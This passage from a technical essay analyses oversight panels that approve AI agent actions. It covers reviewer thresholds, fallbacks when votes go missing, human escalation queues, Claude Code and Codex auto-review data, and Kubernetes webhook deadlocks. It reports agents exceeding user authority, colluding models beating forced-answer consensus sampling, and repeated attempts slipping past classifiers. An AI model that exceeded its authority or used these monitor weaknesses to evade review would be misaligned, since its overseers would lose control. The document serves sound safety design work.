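| Require only four approvals | 4 | Yes | A single gate handles every request |
| Take a majority of those who answered | 1, if the other six are silent | Yes | The silent reviewers would have voted like the rest |
| Apply fixed rules | 0 | Yes, if their records differ | Somebody foresaw the hazard |
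| Emergency override | 0 | Yes | The person using it is right |

### Another round, or other reviewers

The mildest fallback is to give the silent reviewers more time or resend the request. Each reviewer still gives only one verdict, so a harmful action still needs five wrong approvals. The panel gives up its deadline and depends on those reviewers responding.

Asking every reviewer again is riskier, because a model that rejected the deletion once may approve it the next time. Suppose each reviewer's errors are independent from round to round. If the gate starts a new count each round, three rounds let through about 0.05% of harmful requests, three times the rate for one round. If it keeps approvals from earlier rounds, each reviewer has three chances to err, and the rate rises to 1.8%, about a hundred times the rate for one round. The prototype by He and Yu retries only malformed answers,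 with a prompt that restates the required format without revealing the expected verdict.

If two reviewers stay silent, two substitutes could take their places. A harmful action still needs five wrong approvals out of seven if the gate discards late verdicts from the reviewers it replaced. If the gate counts verdicts from all nine, the rate of false approvals rises from 0.018% to 0.089%. Two groups of five out of nine may also share only one member. If that member is Byzantine, two copies of the gate could approve deleting both snapshots.

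An operator who chose the substitutes after seeing the first votes might pick lenient ones, so the prototype uses a fixed procedure to choose them. It ranks eligible reviewers by their authority in the relevant field and by how much they add to the panel's diversity. It breaks ties with a number computed from the request, so the gate can recompute the result.

Choosing substitutes fairly may still produce a worse panel. The bounds on mistaken approvals (e) and unusable votes (u) apply to a particular set of reviewers, so every substitute panel needs its own tests, and a pool of ten reviewers contains 120 possible panels of seven. If so many reviewers are unavailable that no tested panel can decide, He and Yu recommend abstaining or escalating rather than making an "uncalibrated commit".

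### Fewer approvals

With the same seven reviewers, lowering the threshold from five to four lets through about fifteen times as many harmful requests, and, as shown earlier, a threshold of four no longer prevents conflicting approvals. Lowering the threshold to three raises the false approval rate to 2.6%, and one Byzantine reviewer and two mistaken ones could then approve a harmful action by themselves.

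If the gate automatically lowers the threshold to four at the deadline, the threshold is effectively four from the start. The only extra protection is that an action with four approvals must wait ten minutes, during which a third rejection might arrive.

He and Yu propose an emergency fallback that raises the threshold instead. When the tests behind a panel have expired, the panel requires N − f approvals or passes requests to people until new tests are complete. For seven reviewers with one assumed to be Byzantine, this means six approvals. The panel can then tolerate four mistaken approvals instead of three, but if the Byzantine reviewer withholds its vote, one missing or mistaken verdict among the other six blocks a good request.

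### Counting only those who answered

Suppose three of the seven reviewers approve the harmful deletion and the other four would reject it. If two of those four don't answer, the vote is three to two, and a gate that requires only a majority of the answers lets the deletion run. A gate that always requires four approvals would block it, because only three reviewers approve, no matter how many of the others answer.

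In general, if w reviewers wrongly approve and s of the others are silent, the action runs when w is greater than 7 − w − s. Three wrong approvals are enough if at least two other reviewers are silent, and two are enough if at least four are silent. A single mistaken reviewer can approve the deletion if all six others are silent.

Requiring a majority of only the votes received lets more harmful requests through, even when outages are random. If every reviewer answers, a majority vote approves 0.27% of harmful requests. If each vote has a 50% chance of going missing, that rate rises to 1.7% when the panel requires a majority of the votes received, but falls to 0.02% when it always requires four approvals.

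Even if the gate requires at least five answers, the vote of three to two passes, because three is a majority of five. To guarantee at least four approvals, the gate would have to require at least six answers.

The rule is reasonable only if the silent reviewers would have voted like the others. That may be true when a server fails for reasons unrelated to the request. But in Shu's experiment, unreadable verdicts were more common on the programs that had divided the judges, so the missing votes may be the ones that matter most.

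Counting only the reviewers who respond also removes the protection against conflicting approvals. If a broken link leaves three reviewers connected to one copy of the gate and four to the other, the two copies can receive unanimous votes for conflicting actions, because no reviewer belongs to both groups.

### Ethereum's inactivity leak

The blockchain Ethereum uses a slow version of this rule. Its validators vote on blocks of transactions, and each vote is weighted by the validator's stake, the money it has deposited as security. A block becomes final, meaning the protocol should never revoke it, only if validators holding two thirds of the total stake support it. If more than a third of the stake goes offline, no new block can become final.

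eth2book's *Inactivity leak*, a chapter of an online guide to Ethereum, explains the remedy. After more than four epochs (periods of 6.4 minutes) without a final block, the protocol begins to take stake away from validators that are not voting. It continues until the others hold two thirds of what remains. The penalty grows with each missed epoch, but a validator that votes at least 80% of the time loses almost nothing, so the rule mostly spares those with an unreliable connection.

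Pavloff, Amoussou-Guenou and Tucci-Piergiovanni (2024), in *Byzantine Attacks Exploiting Penalties in Ethereum PoS*, worked out how fast this happens. After t epochs, an absent validator keeps a fraction e^(−t²/2²⁵) of its original stake. If validators with a share p of the stake are still voting, their share grows to

p / (p + (1 − p)e^(−t²/2²⁵)).

If validators holding 60% of the stake keep voting, their share reaches two thirds after about 3,100 epochs, or two weeks, when the absent validators have lost a quarter of their stake.

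A network split can turn this remedy into a safety failure. If half the validators cannot communicate with the other half, each half continues its own version of the chain, on which the other half appears absent. *Inactivity Leak unveiled*, a summary of the same analysis, points out that a validator can lose its stake on one chain and keep all of it on the other. According to Pavloff and colleagues, the two chains finalize conflicting blocks after 4,686 epochs, about three weeks, even if every validator has followed the rules.

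That figure assumes that the protocol ejects validators once they have lost nearly half their stake. Sigma Prime's *Inactivity leak under MaxEB (EIP-7251)* notes that ejected validators have to leave through a queue, which would take months to clear if more than a third of validators had to leave. In practice, the conflict would therefore come mostly from the shrinking stakes, which by the formula above would produce it on their own about 15 hours later.

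Before the leak, two groups that each hold two thirds of the stake must share at least a third of it, so finalizing conflicting blocks would require validators with a third of the stake to break the rules. After the leak, each group holds two thirds of a different total, and the groups may have no validators in common. Ethereum in effect replaces the guaranteed overlap with an assumption that no split lasts three weeks. eth2book describes a permanent split as an outcome the design accepts when nobody can fix the problem within a few weeks.

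Byzantine validators can shorten this period by voting on both chains. Pavloff and colleagues calculate that if these validators hold 33% of the stake, conflicting blocks can become final after about 500 epochs, a little over two days. If the validators alternate between the chains to avoid a provable offence, finalizing conflicting blocks takes 556 epochs. Pavloff and colleagues still consider such attacks unlikely, because the conditions would have to last so long.

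The leak first began on Ethereum's main network on 12 May 2023, during nine epochs without a final block. Blockworks' *Ethereum Devs Issue Final Report on Finality SNAFU* reports that two of the programs validators use, including the widely used Prysm, used too much computing power on "mostly worthless" votes. Many validators therefore stopped voting for the same reason. By the formula, a validator absent for all nine epochs would have lost less than 0.001% of its stake to the leak. That is too little to restore finality, so it must have returned because validators came back.

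An oversight panel could reduce the weight of missing reviewers in the same way, but it could not allow three weeks for repairs. To decide within ten minutes, it would have to remove their weight within minutes, and a network split that long could then let two gates delete both snapshots.

### Fixed rules and emergency overrides

Fixed rules need no votes, so silent reviewers cannot delay them, but the rules catch only hazards that somebody has written down. For example, the rule set that He and Yu tested blocks requests to delete a storage volume without a backup tag or to open administrative ports to the public internet. It checks only the structured request and its metadata, not the agent's evidence. None of the listed rules covers deleting files inside a volume, so a request to delete the "active" directory could pass.

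As given earlier, the unsafe approval rate is 34.7% for these rules and 0.3% for the diverse panel. At those rates, if one harmful request in a hundred went to the rules because votes were missing, the overall rate would more than double, to 0.64%. If one in twenty did, it would rise to 2.0%.

A rule set is much safer if it lists what may run instead of what may not. During an outage, the gate could allow only the tested alternatives described earlier, such as adding storage. Many good requests would then wait, but a harmful action could run only if the list was wrong.

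An emergency override, often called a "break-glass" procedure, lets an authorised person run an action without the panel's approval. He and Yu accept that this may be necessary when no panel can form, when model services are down, or when somebody has to act immediately. They recommend strong authentication, a log, a limit on how often people can use the override, and an audit afterwards. The limit caps the number of mistakes and the audit may find them, but neither can reverse an action such as deleting a restore point.

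The override should still go through the gate, which can check that the request is current and record who authorised it. A password that bypasses the gate would break gate integrity even when there was no emergency.

An override that can only stop actions is less risky. While administrators have frozen the system, He and Yu's gate runs no actions. Someone who misused the freeze could delay good actions, which may itself do harm, but could not use it to delete the backups.

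### Sampling an answer that several models share

The panel may also need a fallback when its models have to write something, such as a clean-up script, instead of judging a fixed request. In that case, the models might never produce exactly the same text. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a method that uses the probability each model assigns to a text. It takes k models, of which at least s are assumed to be safe, although nobody needs to know which ones. It then runs for up to R rounds:

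1. Pick one of the k models at random and let it write an output.
2. Ask every model how likely it would have been to write that output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest answers divided by the average of all k answers. Otherwise, start another round.

If no round accepts an output, the method abstains.

For example, suppose two of three models are safe, and half the time the third writes a particular script with a hidden security hole. Each safe model writes the same script with probability 0.1%. A round proposes the script with probability 16.7% and then accepts it with probability 0.6%, so it returns the script 0.1% of the time, the same rate as the safe models alone.

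The calculation works for any set of harmful outputs, even if nobody can recognise them. In each round, the chance of returning a harmful output is no higher than the average risk of the s safest models. Over R rounds, the chance is at most R times that average.

The chance of abstaining depends on how much the models' outputs overlap. Let Z be the sum, over all possible outputs, of the average of the s lowest probabilities the models give that output. Each round accepts an output with probability Z, so the method abstains after R rounds with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ. More rounds make abstention less likely but weaken the limit on risk. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method can lower either the chance of abstaining or the risk without raising the other, if risk means the worst case over all choices of which s models are safe.

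If most of the models are safe, the others cannot make the method always abstain. The overlap of the safe models is the sum, over all outputs, of the lowest probability that any of them assigns to that output. It is 1 if the safe models behave identically and 0 if they have no output in common. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9ᴿ, which is 59% for five rounds. But the overlap can be tiny for long texts, even between harmless models.

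The limit on risk is useful only if the safe models' own risk is far below 1/R. If each one writes a harmful script 10% of the time, five rounds give a limit of 50%. The method is therefore better suited to rare, deliberate sabotage than to the ordinary misjudgements that reviewers share.

Kalai and colleagues tested the method with three image sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its pictures. In 30 trials per setting, the method never returned a picture with a hidden number. It abstained in 37% of trials with one round and in none with four rounds. The test was easy, because the dishonest source gave its own pictures a probability of one and every other picture a probability of zero.

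### What happens when the method must answer

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that abstaining is unacceptable for ordinary tasks such as medical diagnosis or programming. Its alternative, Reliable Consensus Sampling, always returns an answer. It runs the same R rounds but keeps the outputs it rejects. If every round fails, it takes up to s of the rejected outputs, choosing those that came closest to acceptance. For each of these, it adds up the n − s highest probabilities, where n is the number of models, and it returns the output with the largest total.

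The paper shows that the risk is at most

Rμ + (1 − Z)ᴿρ,

where μ is the average risk of the safe models and ρ is the probability that the forced answer is harmful. The proof then treats the second term as negligible, because (1 − Z)ᴿ shrinks exponentially as R grows. That holds for a fixed Z and a large enough R, but not for every practical setting. With Z = 0.1 and R = 5, the method reaches the forced step with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If half of the forced answers were harmful, the second term alone would be 30%.

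More rounds can reduce this term. With the same Z, 44 rounds bring the chance of a forced answer below 1%, but the first term then allows up to 44 times the safe models' risk. If Z were 0.01, getting below 1% would take 459 rounds. The proof shows only that Z is above zero, so it could be far smaller than 0.01.

The forced step can favour an attacker. Suppose four of seven models are safe but almost never write the same thing, while the other three always write the same harmful script. After four rounds, all four rejected outputs are still candidates. Three models give the harmful script a probability of one, so its total of three is higher than any safe output's. It therefore wins if it was proposed in any round, which has a probability of 1 − (4/7)⁴, or 89%. Picking one of the seven models at random would return the script 43% of the time, and the original method would almost always abstain.

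The colluding models in the paper's simulations did less damage than this. The paper reports a "safe rate", the share of all runs that end with an answer from a safe model, so every abstention lowers it. The other runs that produced an answer took it from an unsafe model, though that answer need not be harmful.

| Simulation | Method | From a safe model | From an unsafe model | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
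| Unsafe models in the minority | Consensus Sampling | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
| Unsafe models in the minority | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
| Unsafe models collude | Consensus Sampling | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% |
| Unsafe models collude | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

Always answering produced far more answers from safe models, and these made up a larger share of all answers given. But it also roughly doubled how often a run ended with an answer from an unsafe model. That might be a good trade for a maths question, where somebody can check the answer, but not for a script that will run immediately on the backup volume.

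The paper also describes a compromise in which the method flips a coin after R failed rounds to decide whether to abstain or give a forced answer. With Z = 0.1 and R = 5, it would still force an answer about 30% of the time. It would be safer to treat each forced answer as a new proposal for the panel, so that the script would still need five approvals to run.

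## What happens when the decision passes to a person?

In many designs, the last fallback is a person. If the model reviewers can't settle the backup request, the gate sends it to an engineer and follows the engineer's verdict. Like any other reviewer, the engineer may be wrong or fail to answer, but the engineer's capacity is fixed. A company can start more copies of a model within minutes, while a case that takes an engineer three minutes still takes three minutes when fifty others are waiting. Jarmak (2026) writes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that review capacity in large organisations was scarce even before agents began producing changes.

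### Sixty cases an hour for two engineers

Suppose a gate receives 2,000 requests an hour and escalates 3% of them, or 60, to two engineers. Each case takes an engineer three minutes, so together they can handle 40 an hour, and the backlog grows by 20 an hour. A case that arrives t minutes into the shift has about t/3 others ahead of it. The engineers finish two cases every three minutes, so the new case waits about t/2 minutes.

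If each case has a ten-minute deadline, a case that arrives at minute 14 waits seven minutes, takes three to review and just meets the deadline. Later cases miss it. The gate can drop expired cases from the queue, but engineers who always take the oldest remaining case will keep opening cases that are about to expire, and will reach their verdicts after the gate has acted. Nearly every escalated request then gets the default action, whatever the engineers think of it.

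If the engineers skip any case with less than three minutes left, they can decide 40 of the 60 in time, and the default applies to the other 20. No other order would let them decide more. A longer deadline only postpones the problem. With a one-hour deadline for each case, verdicts start arriving late after just under two hours.

| Share of requests escalated | Cases per hour | Most that two engineers can decide |
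|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | All |
| 3% | 60 | 67% |
| 10% | 200 | 20% |
| All, because the model reviewers are down | 2,000 | 2% |

A third engineer would raise capacity to exactly 60, which still isn't enough, because cases arrive irregularly and engineers can't use idle time from quiet periods to handle later cases. With four engineers, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about a minute and a half if cases arrive independently. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, examines failures that include oversight saturating faster than people can intervene.

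### Do people catch what they are asked to catch?

The calculation assumes that an engineer reaches a good verdict in three minutes. Data from the makers of coding agents suggest that people who approve many requests often stop reading them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user before running most commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness.

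To test for carelessness, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An engineer who handles 20 cases an hour would reach the fiftieth in two and a half hours. However, difficult cases with three minutes each may hold attention better than routine commands.

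Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, decides instead of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89.0%. It caught 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers caught 6 that it let through. Letting either the testers or the classifier block a command would have raised the share caught only to 89.6%. If their errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses. So the testers were weak reviewers, and they also tended to miss the same commands as the classifier.

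An approval from such a reviewer is very weak evidence that a command is acceptable. If people approve 97% of acceptable commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones, each approval multiplies the odds that a command is acceptable by about 1.1. For the reviewers with 10% error rates in earlier examples, the multiplier was nine. The 1.1 is rough because the two percentages come from different groups of people.

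Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, and the testers were not protecting their own code, which may have made them careless. They also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

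Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those plans are surely rejected for their quality rather than for any danger, but the difference is a reason to ask people rarely, and about a whole plan instead of each command.

Constant prompts also lead people to turn off permission checks, as safety engineers found with false alarms in factories. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips these checks. Almost half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets the agent run nearly any command without asking. OpenAI found the same habit among users of its own coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) mentions a settings file that always allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself with every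 check turned off.

### What coding agents send to people

Both companies now let a model make the first decision. Each uses a single reviewer rather than a panel, but their published rules show in detail when a person gets involved.

Codex normally works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox, a separate agent reviews the request. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed review. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. At the same ratio, 2,000 reviewed requests an hour would produce about eight cases for people, which two engineers could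 easily handle.

Claude Code reads files and edits the user's project without review, and a classifier judges most other actions. According to the product's documentation, when an action is blocked, the agent is told why so that it can try something else. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar limit for Codex, which ends the agent's current turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

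These limits reduce the risk from repeated attempts but do not remove it. If a reviewer misses each harmful attempt 17% of the time, independently, there is a 43% chance that one gets through before three blocks in a row stop the agent. The 17% comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which tested an earlier version on "overeager" actions, where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised.

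| Test | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked | 0.4% of 10,000 | 0.9% of reviewed actions |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
| Planted attacks or leaks missed | 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections |

The columns don't show which product is safer, because the companies used different test sets. The 17% is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. OpenAI's 0.7% for prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that the agent reads) leaves out destructive deletions and data tampering. Including them raises the figure to 9.8%, although Trębacz and colleagues think most of the additional misses were not serious enough to block.

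In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Similarly, a reviewer could take the instruction to keep disk use below 80% as permission to delete the restore points.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a stress test with 128 scenarios, in which the result was much worse. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 that did not. A stress test is weak evidence of the error rate in ordinary use, but this one suggests that the rate depends heavily on how clearly the user has stated what the agent may do.

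### When nobody can answer

Neither product runs an action just because its reviewer has failed. Claude Code denies the action if the classifier returns no verdict. When Anthropic's servers run the check, the agent's turn stops after ten responses in a row without a verdict, according to Anthropic's list of error messages. Codex also denies the action after an error or a timeout, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. But it reports timeouts separately and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe. "Quittable" consensus likewise distinguishes a failure from an objection.

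A person can serve as a fallback only if one is present. For instance, if a conversation grows too long for Claude Code's classifier to check, the user gets an ordinary permission prompt. In an unattended run, the action doesn't run and the agent carries on with other work. According to Anthropic's current documentation, an unattended agent also continues after repeated blocks, whereas the earlier design ended the whole run. Continuing preserves more of the agent's useful work, but it also gives an agent attempting a harmful action more chances to find a version the classifier will pass.

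Codex lets a user approve a denied action, but only for one retry of exactly the same action. The retry still goes through the reviewer, which treats the user's approval as evidence and can refuse again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

A gate can also avoid some escalations by changing the request. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists narrowing an agent's permissions and modifying an action's details as alternatives to asking a person. For the backup volume, the gate could limit the deletion to files older than thirty days that also exist in a tested snapshot.

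### When the cars all asked at once

The calculation with four engineers assumed that cases arrive independently, but a single event can cause many at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, including traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo told California's utilities regulator in a filing that a car waits until somebody answers, which usually happens promptly. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area.

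Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the outage caused a spike in requests for confirmation, and the backlog delayed answers, leaving some cars waiting in streets that were already jammed. The cars managed well at first, but a Waymo director told city supervisors that the difficulty grew as the blackout lasted into the evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* cites company data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, or about two per car. Workers had to move more than 60 cars by hand.

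The surge that created the backlog also slowed the hotline that emergency services use to report stranded cars to Waymo. The company acknowledged the slowdown at a hearing summarised by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. City dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency staff once spent 53 minutes on hold.

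Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, when it operated on a smaller scale, and they had worked during smaller outages. An average escalation rate is therefore a poor guide to how many staff an operator needs if one event can trigger many escalations. Four engineers can handle 60 cases spread over an hour. If all 60 arrive together with a ten-minute deadline, they can finish only 12, and the other 48 get the default action.

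Waymo's main remedy was to have its cars send fewer requests. It began giving them information about regional outages so they could cross dark intersections more decisively. On the day itself, it also paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park. A panel operator could prepare in a similar way for requests that share a cause. If a model provider goes down, the gate could group the affected requests and ask an engineer one question about the outage instead of hundreds about individual requests. One wrong answer would affect the whole group, so grouping suits decisions to postpone routine work better than decisions to approve deletions.

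### Choosing cases with a statistical guarantee

The operator still has to decide which requests should go to a person. One way is to use conformal prediction, a statistical technique that provides a guarantee about the harmful requests the gate approves on its own.

Suppose the gate gives every request a suspicion score, such as the number of reviewers who did not approve it. The operator scores 99 requests known to be harmful. From then on, the gate approves only requests that score below the lowest of those 99 scores and sends all others to a person. If a new harmful request comes from the same source as the 99, each of the 100 is equally likely to have the lowest score. The gate approves the new one only if it scores lower than all the others, which happens at most 1% of the time. This limit holds even if the reviewers are inaccurate or their errors are correlated.

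With n harmful examples and a limit of α, the gate uses the kth lowest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. A limit of 0.1% therefore needs at least 999 harmful examples. With fewer, k is zero and the gate has to send everything to a person.

A more common version of the method gives each request a set of possible verdicts, which contains the right one in at least, say, 95% of cases. The gate acts if the set contains a single verdict and escalates if it contains both. The 95% covers all requests, including the escalated ones, where the set can't be wrong because it contains both verdicts. If the gate escalates half of all requests, up to 10% of the automatic decisions could therefore be wrong.

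When reviewers are poor, more requests have to go to people to maintain the guarantee. The two panels compared earlier each have seven reviewers with 10% error rates, but in one the reviewers err independently and in the other they tend to err on the same misleading requests. An operator who wants the panel to approve at most 1% of harmful requests by itself, and has enough test data to know the error rates, can let the independent panel approve any request that gets four votes. That leaves about 0.3% of acceptable requests for people, or six an hour out of 2,000. In the correlated panel, requiring six votes would still let through 3.3% of harmful requests, so approval has to be unanimous. People would then have to judge 29% of the acceptable requests, or 580 an hour, more than fourteen times what two engineers can handle. If the operator had only 99 harmful examples to test with, there would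 be a 56% chance that the correlated panel had unanimously approved at least one of them, in which case the gate would have to escalate every request.

Anthropic measured the same tradeoff in its classifier, which has no conformal guarantee. In the version it tested, a fast filter missed 6.6% of overeager actions and flagged 8.5% of ordinary ones. A slower second stage then rechecked the flagged actions, which cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. At 2,000 requests an hour, people replacing the second stage would have about 170 ordinary requests to clear each hour. If they were as inattentive as the paid testers and caught only 13.6% of the overeager actions the filter flagged, they would stop about 13% of all overeager actions, compared with 83% for the two-stage classifier. A warning from the filter might make people more alert, but the operator would need to measure that.

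The conformal guarantee, like the tested bounds on reviewers' mistakes, covers only requests that resemble the test requests. It also holds only on average, so the gate could approve far more than 1% of harmful requests of one particular kind, such as backup deletions. Finally, it covers only requests that the gate approves by itself, so it no longer limits the number of harmful actions if the queue overflows and escalated requests run by default.

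### Two people under the EU AI Act

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, people must be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively and should be enabled to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a surveillance camera with a database, Article 14(5) also requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This two-person rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

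The two-person rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027. The rule does not cover an agent that deletes backups, though an operator could adopt it voluntarily.

In panel terms, this is a threshold of two out of two, so either person can block the action. The article sets no deadline for the second verdict, so the action waits until it arrives. If both engineers in the queue example had to review every case, they could decide 20 an hour instead of 40. The gain in safety depends on how attentive they are and whether they err on the same cases. Two people who each catch 13.6% of dangerous requests would together catch 25% if their errors were independent, but only 13.6% if they always missed the same ones. Requiring them to verify separately helps make their errors more independent, as blind verdicts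 do on a panel.

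## Where does a panel stall, and which rules invite manipulation?

A panel can stall even if every reviewer is honest, attentive and nearly always right. Suppose the gate keeps its log on the backup volume that is filling up. Once the volume is full, the gate can't record votes, so it can't approve the clean-up that would free space. No attacker caused this, and adding reviewers would not help. Other stalls and errors happen because a rule rewards reviewers for staying silent or proposers for asking again.

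### Repairs that need the panel's approval

Operators of Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many servers, also face this problem. Every change to a Kubernetes cluster goes through a central API server, which operators can configure to consult another program, called an admission webhook, before accepting a change. This setup resembles a gate with one reviewer. According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, the server waits 10 seconds for an answer by default and 30 at most. If no answer arrives, a setting called the failure policy determines whether the server rejects the change ("Fail", the default) or lets it through ("Ignore").

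The webhook often runs inside the cluster it guards. If it checks every new Pod, the unit in which Kubernetes starts programs, and its own Pod dies, the replacement can't start under "Fail" because it needs approval from the webhook that is down. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* describes less obvious versions of this deadlock. If two webhooks check each other's Pods and both go down, neither can start again. A webhook may also check the networking plugin it depends on. If a working webhook admits only Pods with a certain label and its own Pods lack that label, it will reject its replacements when they have to move to another server.

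iximiuz Labs' *Incident replay* retells an outage at Jetstack, a company that specialises in Kubernetes. Automatic maintenance recycled the servers on which a webhook was running. The webhook covered a broad range of changes under "Fail", so the API server rejected every change, including those needed for the recovery. An engineer who blogs as zwindler describes an upgrade after which the API server itself was unreachable, because of a deadlock with the policy tool Kyverno.

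Switching to "Ignore" would prevent such deadlocks, but it would also let every change through while the webhook was down. Kubernetes recommends "Ignore" for webhooks that modify requests, combined with a separate check of the final result. Requests can then proceed when a modifying webhook fails, but the final check also needs a default for when it fails, and it can still block its own repair.

The usual remedy is to exempt the part of the cluster where the webhook runs, so that its replacements can start without its approval. Kubebuilder, a toolkit for building such programs, recommends the same exemption for a first installation, which can deadlock for the same reason. But the webhook then checks nothing in the exempt area, so Kubernetes also advises operators to limit who has access to that area.

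Exemptions can leave larger gaps. According to Kubernetes' *KEP-5793*, a design proposal from 2026, the API server does not send changes to webhook settings to any webhook, to prevent circular dependence. Anyone with enough privileges can therefore delete the settings and so remove the check. The proposal lets operators keep some rules in files on the API server's own disk, where nobody can change them through the API. These rules apply from the first request and can protect the webhook settings. This again reduces liveness, because a server that finds an invalid file at startup does not start.

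The operator of an oversight panel should list everything the panel needs to decide, such as model servers, signing keys, the list of reviewers and disk space for the log. Engineers must be able to repair each of these without a vote. A panel of seven reviewers with a threshold of five can still approve replacements after two reviewers fail, but not after a third fails, because only four are left. The panel should therefore approve a replacement after the first failure.

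The gate can also allow a short list of repairs without a vote, such as restarting a reviewer at its current version or restoring the last approved list of reviewers. The list should not include adding new reviewers, since whoever controlled that repair could fill the panel with reviewers of their choosing. But if a failure needs a repair that isn't on the list, the panel stays down until somebody uses the emergency override.

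### When a provider goes down

If approval requires five of seven reviewers and three of them depend on one model provider, an outage at that provider leaves four, and the panel can't approve anything. Placing at most two reviewers with each provider prevents this, but requires at least four providers. One outage then leaves five reviewers, all of whom must approve. If each reviewer independently rejects 10% of acceptable requests by mistake, the panel refuses 41% of them during the outage, compared with 2.6% normally. Standby reviewers from another provider can bring the rate back down, as long as the operator has tested the panels that would include them.

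Different providers may still share infrastructure. In October 2025, a fault at AWS, Amazon's cloud company, emptied the address record for its database service DynamoDB in one region. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* reports that this also took down the AWS services there that depended on DynamoDB. Two model companies that relied on that region could have failed together, so an operator needs to know where each provider runs its servers as well as who owns them.

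### Approvals that expire before use

The AWS fault began with a check that went out of date. Several copies of a program update the company's address records by applying new plans. According to AWS, each copy checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the last one applied. One copy ran so slowly that a newer plan was already in place by the time it applied its own. As The Pragmatic Engineer explains, another copy then detected that an old plan was in use and deleted it, which removed all the addresses.

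The state counter in the design by He and Yu guards against this kind of error, because the gate checks again at execution. But every change that advances the counter also sends pending approvals back for review, which can cause a stall.

The requests that most need careful review are the most likely to stall, even if every reviewer approves them every time, because their reviews take longer. In He and Yu's prototype, the median review took 1.45 seconds for low-risk requests and 4.12 seconds for high-risk ones. If relevant changes occur at random, every two seconds on average, a low-risk request needs about two attempts and a high-risk one about eight.

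Keeping a separate counter for each resource doesn't help if the backup volume changes constantly. In that case, after two approvals have expired, the gate could reserve the volume and block other changes to it until the vote is over. Everything else that needs the volume then has to wait, so the reservation should expire after a few minutes, and emergency actions should be able to override it.

Another option is to tie each vote to the facts it depends on, such as the list of tested snapshots, instead of to a counter. An approval would then stay valid after a change that didn't affect those facts. This reduces liveness less than a reservation does, but if someone leaves a fact off the list, the gate may act on an approval that no longer holds.

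### Waiting for a good leader

A gate that counts votes on a fixed request needs no leader, but replicated gates often do. So does a panel that chooses between plans by voting on one member's proposal. A faulty leader can waste a round by proposing something unacceptable or nothing. If two of seven members are faulty and the role rotates, the faulty members can waste at most two rounds in a row. But if each round takes four minutes, the third round ends after twelve minutes, too late for a ten-minute deadline.

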